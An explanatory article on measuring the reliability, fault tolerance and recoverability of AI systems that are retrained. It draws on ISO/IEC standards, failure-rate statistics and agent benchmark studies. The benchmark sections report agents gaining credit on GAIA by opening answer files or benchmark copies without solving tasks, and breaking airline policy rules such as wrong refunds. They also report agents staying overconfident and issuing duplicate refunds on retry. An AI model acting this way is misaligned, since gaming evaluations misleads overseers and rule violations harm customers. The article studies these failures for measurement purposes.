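# Measuring reliability, fault tolerance and recoverability in AI systems that are retrained

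## Reliability, fault tolerance, recoverability and retraining

A reliable system does its job without failing. A fault-tolerant system keeps doing its job while some part is defective, and a recoverable one returns to proper working order after a breakdown. Engineers have measured these qualities for decades in telephone exchanges, aircraft and databases. Most of their measurements rest on the assumption, rarely stated, that people will use the same system that was tested.

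That assumption is harder to maintain for machine-learning systems, because developers often keep changing them after release. Such a system contains a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers (its parameters) that a training procedure has set from data. Retraining here means any change to a model's learned parameters after somebody has collected evidence about it, from a small adjustment to training afresh. A version is one fixed state of the model together with its prompts (standing written instructions), tools, data sources and safeguards. If a hospital tests one version in March and runs another in April, it has test results for a system it no longer uses. The central problem of the subject is working out whether such results are still useful, since they may be very useful or useless.

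### Why "reliable" is not yet a measurable claim

A quality attribute is a property used to judge how well a system does its work, as distinct from what work it does. For example, translating a letter is a function, while speed, security and the ability to run without breaking down are quality attributes. When a customer or regulator requires an attribute, software engineers call it a non-functional requirement.

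An attribute such as reliability needs a measure before anyone can evaluate it. *Measurement of product quality*, a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes how to construct one (ISO/IEC, 2026). The evaluator picks properties that can be counted or timed, such as hours of operation and number of failures, obtains a value for each by a stated method, and combines the values by a formula. For instance, hours divided by failures gives the mean time between failures. The draft sets no pass marks, because acceptable values depend on the kind of software, how serious its errors would be, and what its users need.

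Suppose a hospital uses a model that reads referral letters from family doctors and moves the urgent ones to the top of the queue. Nobody can test the claim that this model is reliable until the hospital has decided what counts as a failure, such as an urgent letter left in the routine queue, a routine letter wrongly promoted, or a ten-minute outage. The hospital also needs to specify the operating conditions, meaning which letters the claim covers, including which clinics they come from and whether they are typed or handwritten. It then needs to decide how much use staff will count failures over (the exposure) and how many failures are acceptable. A testable claim might be that, over the next 10,000 letters from the current clinics, the model will leave no more than five urgent letters in the routine queue.

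Specialists can also mean different things by "reliability". The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a catalogue of properties published by the European Defence Agency, takes its definition from a different ISO/IEC standard, on AI terminology, which emphasises consistent intended behaviour and results. The group suggests measuring reliability by test scores on data like the training data and on slightly different data, the ability to recognise very different data, well-judged confidence in predictions, and resistance to inputs altered to mislead the model. The list does not include a period of operation or a count of failures in service. A buyer who asks for "reliability figures" could get either these measures or failure rates in service, and good results on one do not imply good results on the other.

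### The definitions in the ISO/IEC standards

The definitions used from here on come from ISO/IEC (2023), in *Product quality model*, the standard with the number 25010. It divides product quality into nine characteristics. Reliability is the one that concerns a product's capability "to perform specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time" without interruptions or failures. The word "specified" occurs three times, and each occurrence is a blank that the hospital has to fill in. Reliability then has four parts:

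- Faultlessness is the capability to perform the specified functions without fault under normal operation. The 2011 edition had "maturity" in its place.
- Availability is the capability to be operational and accessible when somebody needs the product.
- Fault tolerance is the capability to operate as intended despite faults in hardware or software.
- Recoverability is the capability, after an interruption or a failure, to recover the data directly affected and to re-establish the desired state of the system.

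Availability depends on the other parts of reliability. Faultlessness determines how often a product fails, and recoverability largely determines how long it stays down each time.

In a note to their definition of reliability, ISO/IEC observe that software does not wear out, and they attribute the limits of its reliability to faults in requirements, design and implementation, or to "contextual changes". A retrained model can contain new faults, but retraining fits the definition poorly because the definition assumes one product for the whole of the specified period, and retraining replaces the product partway through. ISO/IEC cover modification separately under maintainability, which is how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can change a product, including by installing updates. Maintainability does not show whether retraining preserves reliability, since a model can be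 easy to update and still get worse with every update.

The companion standard for AI, *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023), adds robustness as a fifth part of reliability. Robustness is how well an AI system maintains "its level of functional correctness" in any circumstances, including outside interference and biased, invalid, hostile or unfamiliar inputs. ISO/IEC accept that machine-learning systems normally get some proportion of cases wrong, so robustness means keeping that proportion steady. Testers cannot try every circumstance, so measuring robustness, like measuring reliability, requires specifying the conditions.

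The addition closest to retraining is functional adaptability, the degree to which a system can accurately acquire information from data, or from the results of its own earlier actions, and use it in later predictions. ISO/IEC place it outside reliability, under whether a product does what its users need. They point out that more adaptability is not always better, since a system that learns from its own uncertain decisions can entrench them. They also note that conventional algorithms usually give the same result for the same inputs, whereas a system that keeps learning may not. Many language models give varying answers even without retraining, because they choose words partly at random. A tester can account for that variation by running the same version many times, but cannot learn from those runs how a retrained version will behave.

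Both standards date from 2023, but only the AI standard, ISO/IEC 25059, is under revision. ISO/IEC still base their 2025 and 2026 drafts on the second edition of 25010, from November 2023. The AI standard came out in June 2023 and is based on the 2011 edition of 25010, which ISO/IEC replaced five months later. The European edition, ISO/IEC (2024), has the same text. National standards bodies could vote on a draft second edition, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. The draft aligns the text with the newer 25010 and adds a quality model for AI services and an attribute for environmental sustainability. It places robustness beside the four parts of reliability and keeps its definition, but still has no separate entry for retraining. ISO list the draft as the future replacement for the 2023 edition, and arc42,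 a website on software quality, already refers to a final draft. CEN lists July 2027 as the publication date.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) gives the standard definition of a fault. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is wrong service that a user can observe. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error may not lead to a failure, because another part of the system may catch it first.

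Suppose that doctors had written the word "urgent" near the top of almost all the urgent letters in the hospital model's training data. The model has learned to rely on that word and has learned little about symptoms. That is the fault, and it does no harm as long as doctors keep writing the word. Then a letter describes the signs of a spinal emergency without using it, and the model computes a low urgency score, which is the error. If the letter goes into the routine queue and the patient waits six weeks, that is a failure. If a simple rule that scans for dangerous symptoms overrides the score, the error does not lead to a failure, and the system has shown some fault tolerance. Recoverability matters when nothing catches the letter, because staff then have to find every letter that the model misplaced, correct the queue and return the service to a state they trust.

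The vocabulary fits learned models less well than it fits ordinary code. A programmer who finds a faulty line can correct it and trace which other parts of the program use it. The hospital's developers would more likely add letters without the word "urgent" to the training data and train again, which can change every parameter in the model. Retraining may remove the old fault and may introduce others, and nobody has a list of the faults in either version.

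### How models change, and how the world changes around them

Retraining takes several forms. They differ mostly in how long a version lasts and in who knows that it has changed.

In a scheduled refresh, the developer retrains the model at fixed intervals on newer data, using much the same code. Each refresh produces a distinct version that the team can test before release. The risk is that the team starts to see refreshes as routine maintenance because nobody has edited the program.

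Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as letters from a new cardiology clinic. This may also affect how the model handles letters from other clinics, because the new examples can alter parameters it uses for those letters too. Some techniques leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on. This still counts as retraining because the add-on also consists of learned parameters.

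A model that learns continually in service updates itself from the cases it handles. Each version may last only a day, or a single case, which leaves no natural pause for testing. ISO/IEC raise the danger of a system entrenching its own decisions, and that danger is greatest with continual learning. If the hospital's model used its own past sorting as evidence of which letters were urgent, it would become steadily more confident in its mistakes.

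A supplier can also replace a model with a retrained one while keeping the same network address and product name. Many organisations are exposed to this because they send requests to a supplier's model over a network and never hold the model themselves. The customer's own code has not changed, so a shift in the answers may be the first sign of the update. The customer's old test report still has the right product name on it, but it covers the previous model.

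A version can also change without retraining, when a team rewrites the prompt, connects a new tool or loosens a safeguard. ISO/IEC give the example of a system that switches between classification models in response to events around it. This system adapts even though no parameters change, and evidence about one of its models does not apply to the others.

Drift occurs when the model stays the same but the conditions it is used in change. The mix of inputs may change, as when a new clinic starts sending letters in a different format, or the right answer may change, as when doctors revise their guidance on which symptoms need a scan within a day. The "contextual changes" in ISO/IEC's note on reliability are a form of drift. Drift and retraining can both make last year's failure rate a poor guide, because the hospital measured it under different conditions or on a different model.

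Drift and retraining tend to occur together, because drift is one of the main reasons for retraining. That makes simple before-and-after figures hard to interpret. The ISO/IEC draft on product quality includes a measure that divides the mean time between failures in the current period by that in the previous one, with a value below 1 indicating decline. If the hospital gets 0.8 after retraining, the new version may be worse, or the letters may have become harder and the new version may be handling them better than the old one would have. To find out, the hospital would have to run both versions on the same recent letters.

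### Assurance and the frozen system

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. It matters most to people who cannot inspect the system themselves, such as regulators, buyers and patients. A developer's confidence in a model is not enough, even if it turns out to be well founded, and test results do not provide assurance until someone states the claim they support.

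Traditionally, a system is designed, tested, approved, released and then left unchanged. The TAID Working Group similarly describes certification as the processes that must be complete before a system is released for operation. This sequence assumes that the system will stay the same after release, which was reasonable for conventional software. Tests sample a system's behaviour, and the results are a good guide to future behaviour only if the system that produced them persists. A finished program comes close to meeting this condition because it does not wear out and every copy is identical. When engineers did change a program, they could read the difference between the old and new code and retest whatever the change affected. They cannot read the difference between old and new learned parameters in this way.

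Some integrity measures presume that a model will not change after training. The TAID Working Group's measures for data integrity include a checksum, a short code that a program computes from the model's stored parameters after training and recomputes before each run. A mismatch shows that something has altered the model. This is a sensible defence against tampering, but a planned monthly refresh would also cause a mismatch.

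A version may also be replaced before staff can finish measuring it. If the hospital handles 5,000 letters a month, its staff need two months to observe the 10,000 letters in the claim above. With a monthly refresh, they can produce a complete figure only by pooling results from different versions.

### An early study of practitioners

By the start of the decade, people who build these systems had begun to treat retraining as a matter for requirements. In *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed ten engineers and researchers, six of them in Sweden, for about half an hour each. All ten thought that non-functional requirements mattered to the success of software and that machine learning affected these requirements. One, a senior data scientist at a machine-learning consultancy, said, "Retrainability is a new non-functional requirement for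 the Machine Learning system." The interviewee explained that nobody has to define when to retrain traditional software, how to do it or on which data. These requirements concern the team's practice, and the remark does not cover the separate requirement of what a model must still be able to do after retraining.

The study is small, and it shows only that the idea was in circulation. Habibullah and Horkoff found their interviewees through colleagues, industry events and referrals. Several did not know the term "non-functional requirement", so the interviewers showed them an older list of software qualities. Habibullah and Horkoff acknowledge that this will have steered the answers towards that list. A functional-safety expert from the car industry knew of no measure that would settle whether a machine-learning system was safe.

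The interviewees also disagreed about what such requirements apply to. Eight said the model, four the software as a whole and two the data, with some giving more than one answer. Asked where measurement takes place, six said the model, four the software and three the data. This disagreement may matter little for a system that nobody retrains, because the model, the data and the surrounding software all stay the same. It matters a good deal once retraining begins. If the hospital's requirement is about how the model sorts letters, staff have to check it again with each new version, whereas a requirement about how quickly they can rebuild a scrambled queue may hold from one version to the next.

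## Measuring reliability

A failure rate is hard to obtain even for a single version that is never retrained, and many published figures that resemble failure rates measure something else. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the older engineering methods to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They say a reliability claim needs documented evidence as well as the three things the hospital had to specify for its letters (a definition of failure, operating conditions and exposure).

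### The four elements of a claim

Failure is harder to define for an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps by operating software tools, than for the hospital's letter sorter. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an agent that issues the right refund after skipping an identity check has failed. They also count a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure, although they warn that the reasoning a model writes out may not be the process that produced its answer, which makes such failures difficult to count. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it cannot support an answer and passes the case to a person. Under that rule, a letter sorter could avoid every failure by referring all letters to a nurse, which would make it useless, so the hospital's claim should also cap the share of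 letters that go to a nurse.

An agent's operating conditions include its users, the mix of requests, the tools it relies on, and any expected drift or hostile input. Evidence of its reliability comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and applies only to the configuration tested or monitored.

Exposure is the element of a reliability measure that people most often leave out. Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads in California report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed the reports for December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had about five times as many disengagements as Pony AI (224 against 43), but its cars had driven about fourteen times as far. Per 1,000 miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements and Pony AI had 0.225. The definition of failure also limits these figures, because a disengagement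 is not a crash, and dangerous driving is not counted if nobody takes over.

Public knowledge of AI failures comes mostly from incident reports, which describe failures in detail but don't record exposure, the number of times the system was used. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to. Nobody outside the airline knows how many customers asked the chatbot the same thing and got a correct answer, so its error rate could be one in ten or one in a hundred thousand. A rise in reported incidents could also come from heavier use or more press coverage. Pan and colleagues use such reports to classify the causes of failure but decline to calculate rates from them. They say researchers still lack a field repository that records both failures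 and exposure for agents that use tools.

### What benchmark accuracy supplies

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a marking scheme, and accuracy is the share of the tasks that a system gets right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Princeton University, is the most detailed study of how much accuracy leaves out, and it uses two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service clerk, talks to a simulated customer and changes a database of bookings. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the right state. GAIA, in the split the study uses, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the agent's answer must match the correct one.

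Both benchmarks define failure precisely, which many real services do not. However, their operating conditions differ from those of a real service. An airline receives requests in different proportions from those in τ-bench, so 80% accuracy on the benchmark does not mean that a system would handle 80% of the airline's customers correctly.

Accuracy also does not measure how failures are distributed across tasks. Two agents can both have 90% accuracy when one always fails on the same tenth of tasks and the other fails one time in ten on every task. Staff can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they cannot avoid the second agent's failures this way. Misspelling a name also lowers accuracy as much as deleting a database does.

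The marking can also be wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the remaining 26. In some discarded tasks, the answer key required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbade it to cancel, according to Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. In GAIA, agents could get credit without solving the task, by opening a file that contained the correct answer or going straight to a copy of the benchmark online, according to the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The group closed these routes for the final version.

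Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure, can yet apply to agents. They point out that there is no agreed definition of failure for an agent, that nobody can list the requests it may receive, and that its environment keeps changing. Pan and colleagues think the classical statistics will work once operators keep proper records. How much these views differ depends on the system. The classical definition fits a letter sorter well, because it has one job and a countable stream of letters. It fits a general web assistant badly, because there is no defined population of requests to sample. An airline that uses an agent only for refunds can narrow the conditions until sampling becomes possible, but the resulting reliability claim covers only refunds.

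### How much a failure-free test proves

Suppose the hospital tests its model on some letters and finds no failures. The true failure rate probably isn't zero, and the hospital needs to know how high it could still be.

Let p be the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its real use. (A demand is one occasion on which the system has to do its job.) The chance of success on one demand is 1 − p. If the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p makes a long clean run unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

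(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 100 demands without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 0.0295, or about 3%. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the tester needs 2,995 demands without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is no more than 0.05. In general, n demands without a failure give a bound of about 3/n.

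The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this long with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the model meets the claim, because calculating that also requires a prior belief about the model.

Allowing one failure raises the number of demands needed to support the same claim to about 4,740. If testers start again after each failure and report only the final failure-free run, their bound is invalid, because even a poor system will eventually produce such a run.

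The amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same reasoning, direct evidence that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without such an error, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

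Even the modest claim would take the hospital a lot of work to support. If a failure is an urgent letter left in the routine queue, only urgent letters count as demands. If one letter in twenty is urgent, the hospital would need about 59,900 letters to collect 2,995 urgent ones, which takes about a year at 5,000 letters a month. Somebody would also have to read the routine queue closely enough to find every urgent letter in it, because any they missed would be counted as successes.

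The bound also depends on three assumptions:

- *The demands are independent.* If one clinic uses a template that confuses the model, all of that clinic's letters may fail together, and 300 letters from it may be worth little more than one. The California reports show such clustering. Pan and colleagues compared the monthly counts with what they would expect from independent events. The variance was about twice as large for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI, so they widened the margins of error.
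- *The sample is representative of real use.* A test on typed letters gives no bound for handwritten ones. A collection of deliberately difficult letters is a good way to find faults, but a failure rate on it is not the failure rate in service.
- *The system is fixed.* One version has to handle all the test letters and also the letters that the claim is about. Retraining breaks this assumption.

### Repeated runs of the same task

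Testers often have far fewer than 2,995 tasks, and running the same ones several times does not make up the difference. Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary on the same task, but they provide little evidence about tasks it has never seen. If an agent succeeds in all five runs on each of τ-bench's 26 tasks, the formula gives a bound of 2.3% for 130 demands. But the agent has faced only 26 different situations, and the bound for 26 demands is 10.9%.

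One way to score repeated runs is pass^k, which counts only the tasks on which all k runs succeed. If an agent has a 0.9 chance of success on each independent run, its chance of succeeding on all of eight runs is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. This is the relevant figure for an operator who gives the agent the same job eight times and has nobody checking the results.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) applied the measure to 507 simulated business workflows in areas such as retail, hotels and car insurance. To succeed, the agent had to follow company policy and leave the records in the correct final state with no side effects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of workflows in a single run, but on only 47.53% in all of 20 runs. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), the figures were 57.37% and 17.60%.

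If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every workflow, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about 3 workflows in 10,000. It did so on nearly half of them, so its failures must be concentrated in particular workflows. Kimi-K3 spreads its failures more widely. The two models differ by nine points on a single run and by thirty on all 20, so an operator who compared only their accuracy would miss the larger gap. Even 20 successful runs on a workflow leave room for a failure rate of up to 14% on it, by the formula above.

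Other researchers are developing statistical tests of run-to-run consistency. Pan and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' study as an example, along with *Consistency as a Testable Property* (2026) by Raj and colleagues, which proposes statistical methods for evaluating agents. Pan and colleagues caution that most of this work consists of preprints on simulated tasks, and that it cannot support failure-rate estimates until field observations confirm it.

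Rabanser and colleagues designed outcome consistency to measure consistency without simply tracking accuracy. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04.

An agent that always fails also has an outcome consistency of 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* lists an agent with 12.9% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same consistency as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has 79.2% accuracy. The number of runs also affects the score. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because five results never split evenly and sometimes all agree. Scores based on five runs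 are therefore not comparable with scores based on twenty.

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency contained a statistical error that gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so four successes in five counted the same as three. Princeton reports that four readers independently pointed this out, and the version in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) corrects it. Scores quoted from the preprint are out of date.

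### Fifteen agents under test

For the ICML version, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. They also changed the format of the data and tools, and injected tool failures. Most agents handled the tool failures well.

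The table lists some of the τ-bench scores from Princeton's pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models. Every column except accuracy is scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last two columns, calibration and discrimination, measure how well an agent's confidence predicts its success.

| Model (release) | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination |
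|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Outcome consistency was low for all models, and better models did not reliably score higher. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points and outcome consistency by about 0.03. Google's models are an exception, rising from 0.66 to 0.79 between the two in the table. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Consistent failure may also be part of the explanation, given how the score treats it.

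They measured the consistency of agents' actions separately from the consistency of their results. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions. Agents scored much higher on the first than on the second. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for its mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. This variation would matter to an auditor who has to reconstruct what an agent did, while someone who uses an agent to generate ideas might prefer it. Costs also varied between runs, especially on GAIA.

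Prompt robustness is accuracy on the reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The rewording imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and small errors. Scores differed widely between models, from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. The same rewording usually reduced accuracy less on τ-bench, where an agent has few valid actions. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start a different web search and lead the agent further from the answer. Because the score is a ratio, an agent with low accuracy on the original instructions can still score well, as Claude 3 Haiku does in the table.

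### Confidence and whether to trust it

If an agent could tell when it was likely to be wrong, its operator could send those cases to a person and tolerate a higher failure rate on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Many more refined methods need access to a model's internal workings, which customers of the large suppliers do not have.

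Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent gets 80% of tasks right when it claims 80% confidence. To calculate the score, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, average the gaps weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1.

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. It is the fraction of all pairs of one successful and one failed task in which the successful task has the higher confidence. A score of 1 means this is always the case, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

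An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose the hospital's model sorts 90% of letters correctly and reports 90% confidence for every letter. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't help staff decide which letters to check. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this on τ-bench, with 0.81 for calibration and 0.52 for discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (counting success as 1 and failure as 0), which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. They subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

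They report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. For example, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.71 to 0.79 and discrimination fell from 0.75 to 0.72.

The gains in calibration on τ-bench may not come from better self-knowledge. Rabanser and colleagues found every agent overconfident on that benchmark. If an agent is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration gap. Calculated this way from the table, average confidence is about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku (20.5% accuracy plus a 67-point gap), about 88% for GPT-5.2, about 91% for GPT-5.5, and 95% or more for both Gemini models. By this estimate, agents were nearly as confident in 2024 as in 2026, and their calibration improved mainly because their accuracy rose closer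 to their confidence. On harder tasks, the newer agents might well be as overconfident as their predecessors were.

### Violations and severity

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A common measure of risk multiplies how often a system breaks a rule by how bad the breach is on average:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs.

Pan and colleagues use this formula. Rabanser and colleagues also use it, but subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. For τ-bench, they set rules such as checking a customer's identity, refunding the correct amount and not cancelling a booking without permission. GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken a rule and how seriously. The researchers converted its ratings of low, medium and high severity into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

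GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6, which gives a risk of 0.038 and a safety score of 0.962. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of cases, with an average severity of 0.7, which gives a safety score of 0.55. The most recent models broke rules much less often than earlier ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for all of them.

Multiplying the violation rate by severity can give very different systems the same risk score. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of cases has a risk of 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. So does an agent that commits a grave violation in 2.5% of cases, though few hospitals or banks would be indifferent between the two. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason, because an average would hide rare catastrophes. Small samples are also a problem, since even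 a perfect record on 26 tasks with five runs each could not rule out a grave violation in 2% of cases.

### Two years of small gains

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based score for confidence. Rabanser and colleagues find that the overall score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also rose more slowly than their accuracy.

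Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because current agents are far from perfect accuracy. They accept that a model that gets everything right would also be consistent and well calibrated, and so would not need a separate measure. At 80% accuracy, it still matters a great deal whether the failures are predictable.

The overall reliability score on Princeton's tracker is easy to misread because it is not a probability and does not include accuracy. The agent in last place scores 0.69 but has 16.7% accuracy, so its score does not mean that it works 69% of the time. The leader scores 0.87 and has 74.6% accuracy.

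The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The group ran each benchmark with one scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and carries out its actions, and a different scaffold might produce a different profile. The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which has failings. The researchers also convert its ratings leniently, weighting a 4 out of 10 as low severity although the instructions to the judge describe it as medium.

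The temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, may affect the main finding. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, and they note that this may overstate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher setting. Reasoning models do not offer the setting, so they ran on their suppliers' defaults. Most of the oldest models in the study ran at zero and many of the newer ones did not, which would favour the older models on consistency and could explain some of the lack of progress.

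The tracker's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the site has no scores for Claude Opus 5. The site reports that the general trend held for these four models, and that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Li and colleagues cover Claude Opus 5, but they use different tasks and a different measure, so their results cannot show whether the Princeton trend continues.

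## Measuring fault tolerance

Most agents in the Princeton study kept working when their tools failed, but that result covers only one kind of fault, the kind that occurs outside the model. Testers can cause such faults on purpose, for example with a database timeout, a garbled file or a dead sensor, and see how the system copes. They can't switch a fault inside the model on and off, such as the hospital model's reliance on the word "urgent". The only sign of that fault is a wrong answer that looks much like a right one, and the system around the model has to catch it before it does harm.

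Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe deployment as the stage at which engineers combine a tested model with conventional software, then monitor and update the result. Fault tolerance is a property of the combined system, which can fail even when its parts seem sound. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the model presents as current and a technician follows. They also list ways the loop of steps around a model can fail, such as skipping a check, retrying without limit or asking a person for help too late.

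### Injecting faults on purpose

Fault injection means causing faults deliberately, which makes the test conditions controllable and repeatable. Netflix popularised a version for live services, called chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied the idea to agents.

Suppose the hospital's model looks up each patient's recent test results before it sorts a letter. A fault-injection test then has four steps:

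1. *Choose the faults.* The lookup might time out, return an error message, return half a record or return another patient's record.
2. *Choose a rate.* *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets the chance of a fault at each tool step, from 0 to 0.5, and counts 0.4 and above as high stress. At 0.2, a task with one step has a 20% chance of meeting a fault and a task with ten steps has an 89% chance, so the same setting is much harder on long tasks.
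3. *Run the same letters with and without the faults.* Agents vary between runs anyway, so a second fault-free run helps to show how many letters change from right to wrong by chance.
4. *Compare the results with each other and with what the team expected.* AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends documenting which fallback should start, how much worse the service may get and how long it may take to recover.

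A common summary is a ratio like the one for prompt robustness:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, 1).

If the hospital's model sorts 90% of letters correctly in normal conditions and 81% with faults, the ratio of the second accuracy to the first is 0.9. This ratio means little without the baseline accuracy, and it doesn't measure how much computation the system used. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which alters the information agents receive, found that agents could use substantially more computation when they succeeded despite the alteration.

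Rabanser and colleagues used this ratio with a fault probability of 0.2, injecting interface errors, authentication failures and faulty tool calls. Most models scored close to 1, so the test was too easy to separate them (a ceiling effect). Retrying may explain much of this. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, three attempts all fail only 0.8% of the time. Real outages often last longer than one call, and quick retries don't help when a database is down for an hour.

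Retrying can also do damage. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out that an operation may have succeeded even though it timed out, so an agent that repeats a refund request may pay the customer twice. Their results also suggest that the ceiling depends on which models the testers choose. They studied open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. After a temporary error, five of the six models in the middle of that range repeated the failed call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

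### Faults that give no warning

The ratio does not show whether the system noticed anything wrong, so testers have to follow each injected fault to find out. The system detects a fault if it registers the fault, for example by raising an alarm or passing the letter to a nurse. It contains a fault if no wrong service reaches the user.

Suppose the hospital injects 200 faults. The system detects 160 and contains 150 of those. It misses the other 40, but 25 of them do no harm because the letters are easy to sort without the test results. The system therefore detects 80% of the faults and contains 87.5%. The hospital needs both figures because the second includes the 25 undetected faults, which might have caused failures with harder letters.

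Agents handle silent faults badly. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test bench that changes the replies agents get from their tools, tested five agent configurations against 12 types of fault. On average, the agents passed about nine tests in ten when a tool failed to run properly, but only about five in ten when it returned bad data. In *AgentPerturb*, too, agents often repeated unverified information without recognising that it had changed.

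Diagnosing a fault from the logs is also hard. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) collected logs from 275 runs of five agent systems, some with one of ten injected faults and some with none. Language models that read the logs were often wrong about which fault had occurred and where. For some faults, they were more accurate when they also had the log of a fault-free run on the same input.

### How much depends on the surrounding software

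Tan and colleagues built AgentChaos (2026) to inject faults into the replies that an agent receives from a model over a network. Its 65 settings include server errors, timeouts, empty replies, garbled characters and replies cut off at 30% of their length. A fault may occur once, on 30% of calls, on the first three calls or on every call. The group measured the average drop in each agent system's pass rate across the settings, in percentage points. The table gives the drops on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, for four systems that each ran on four models.

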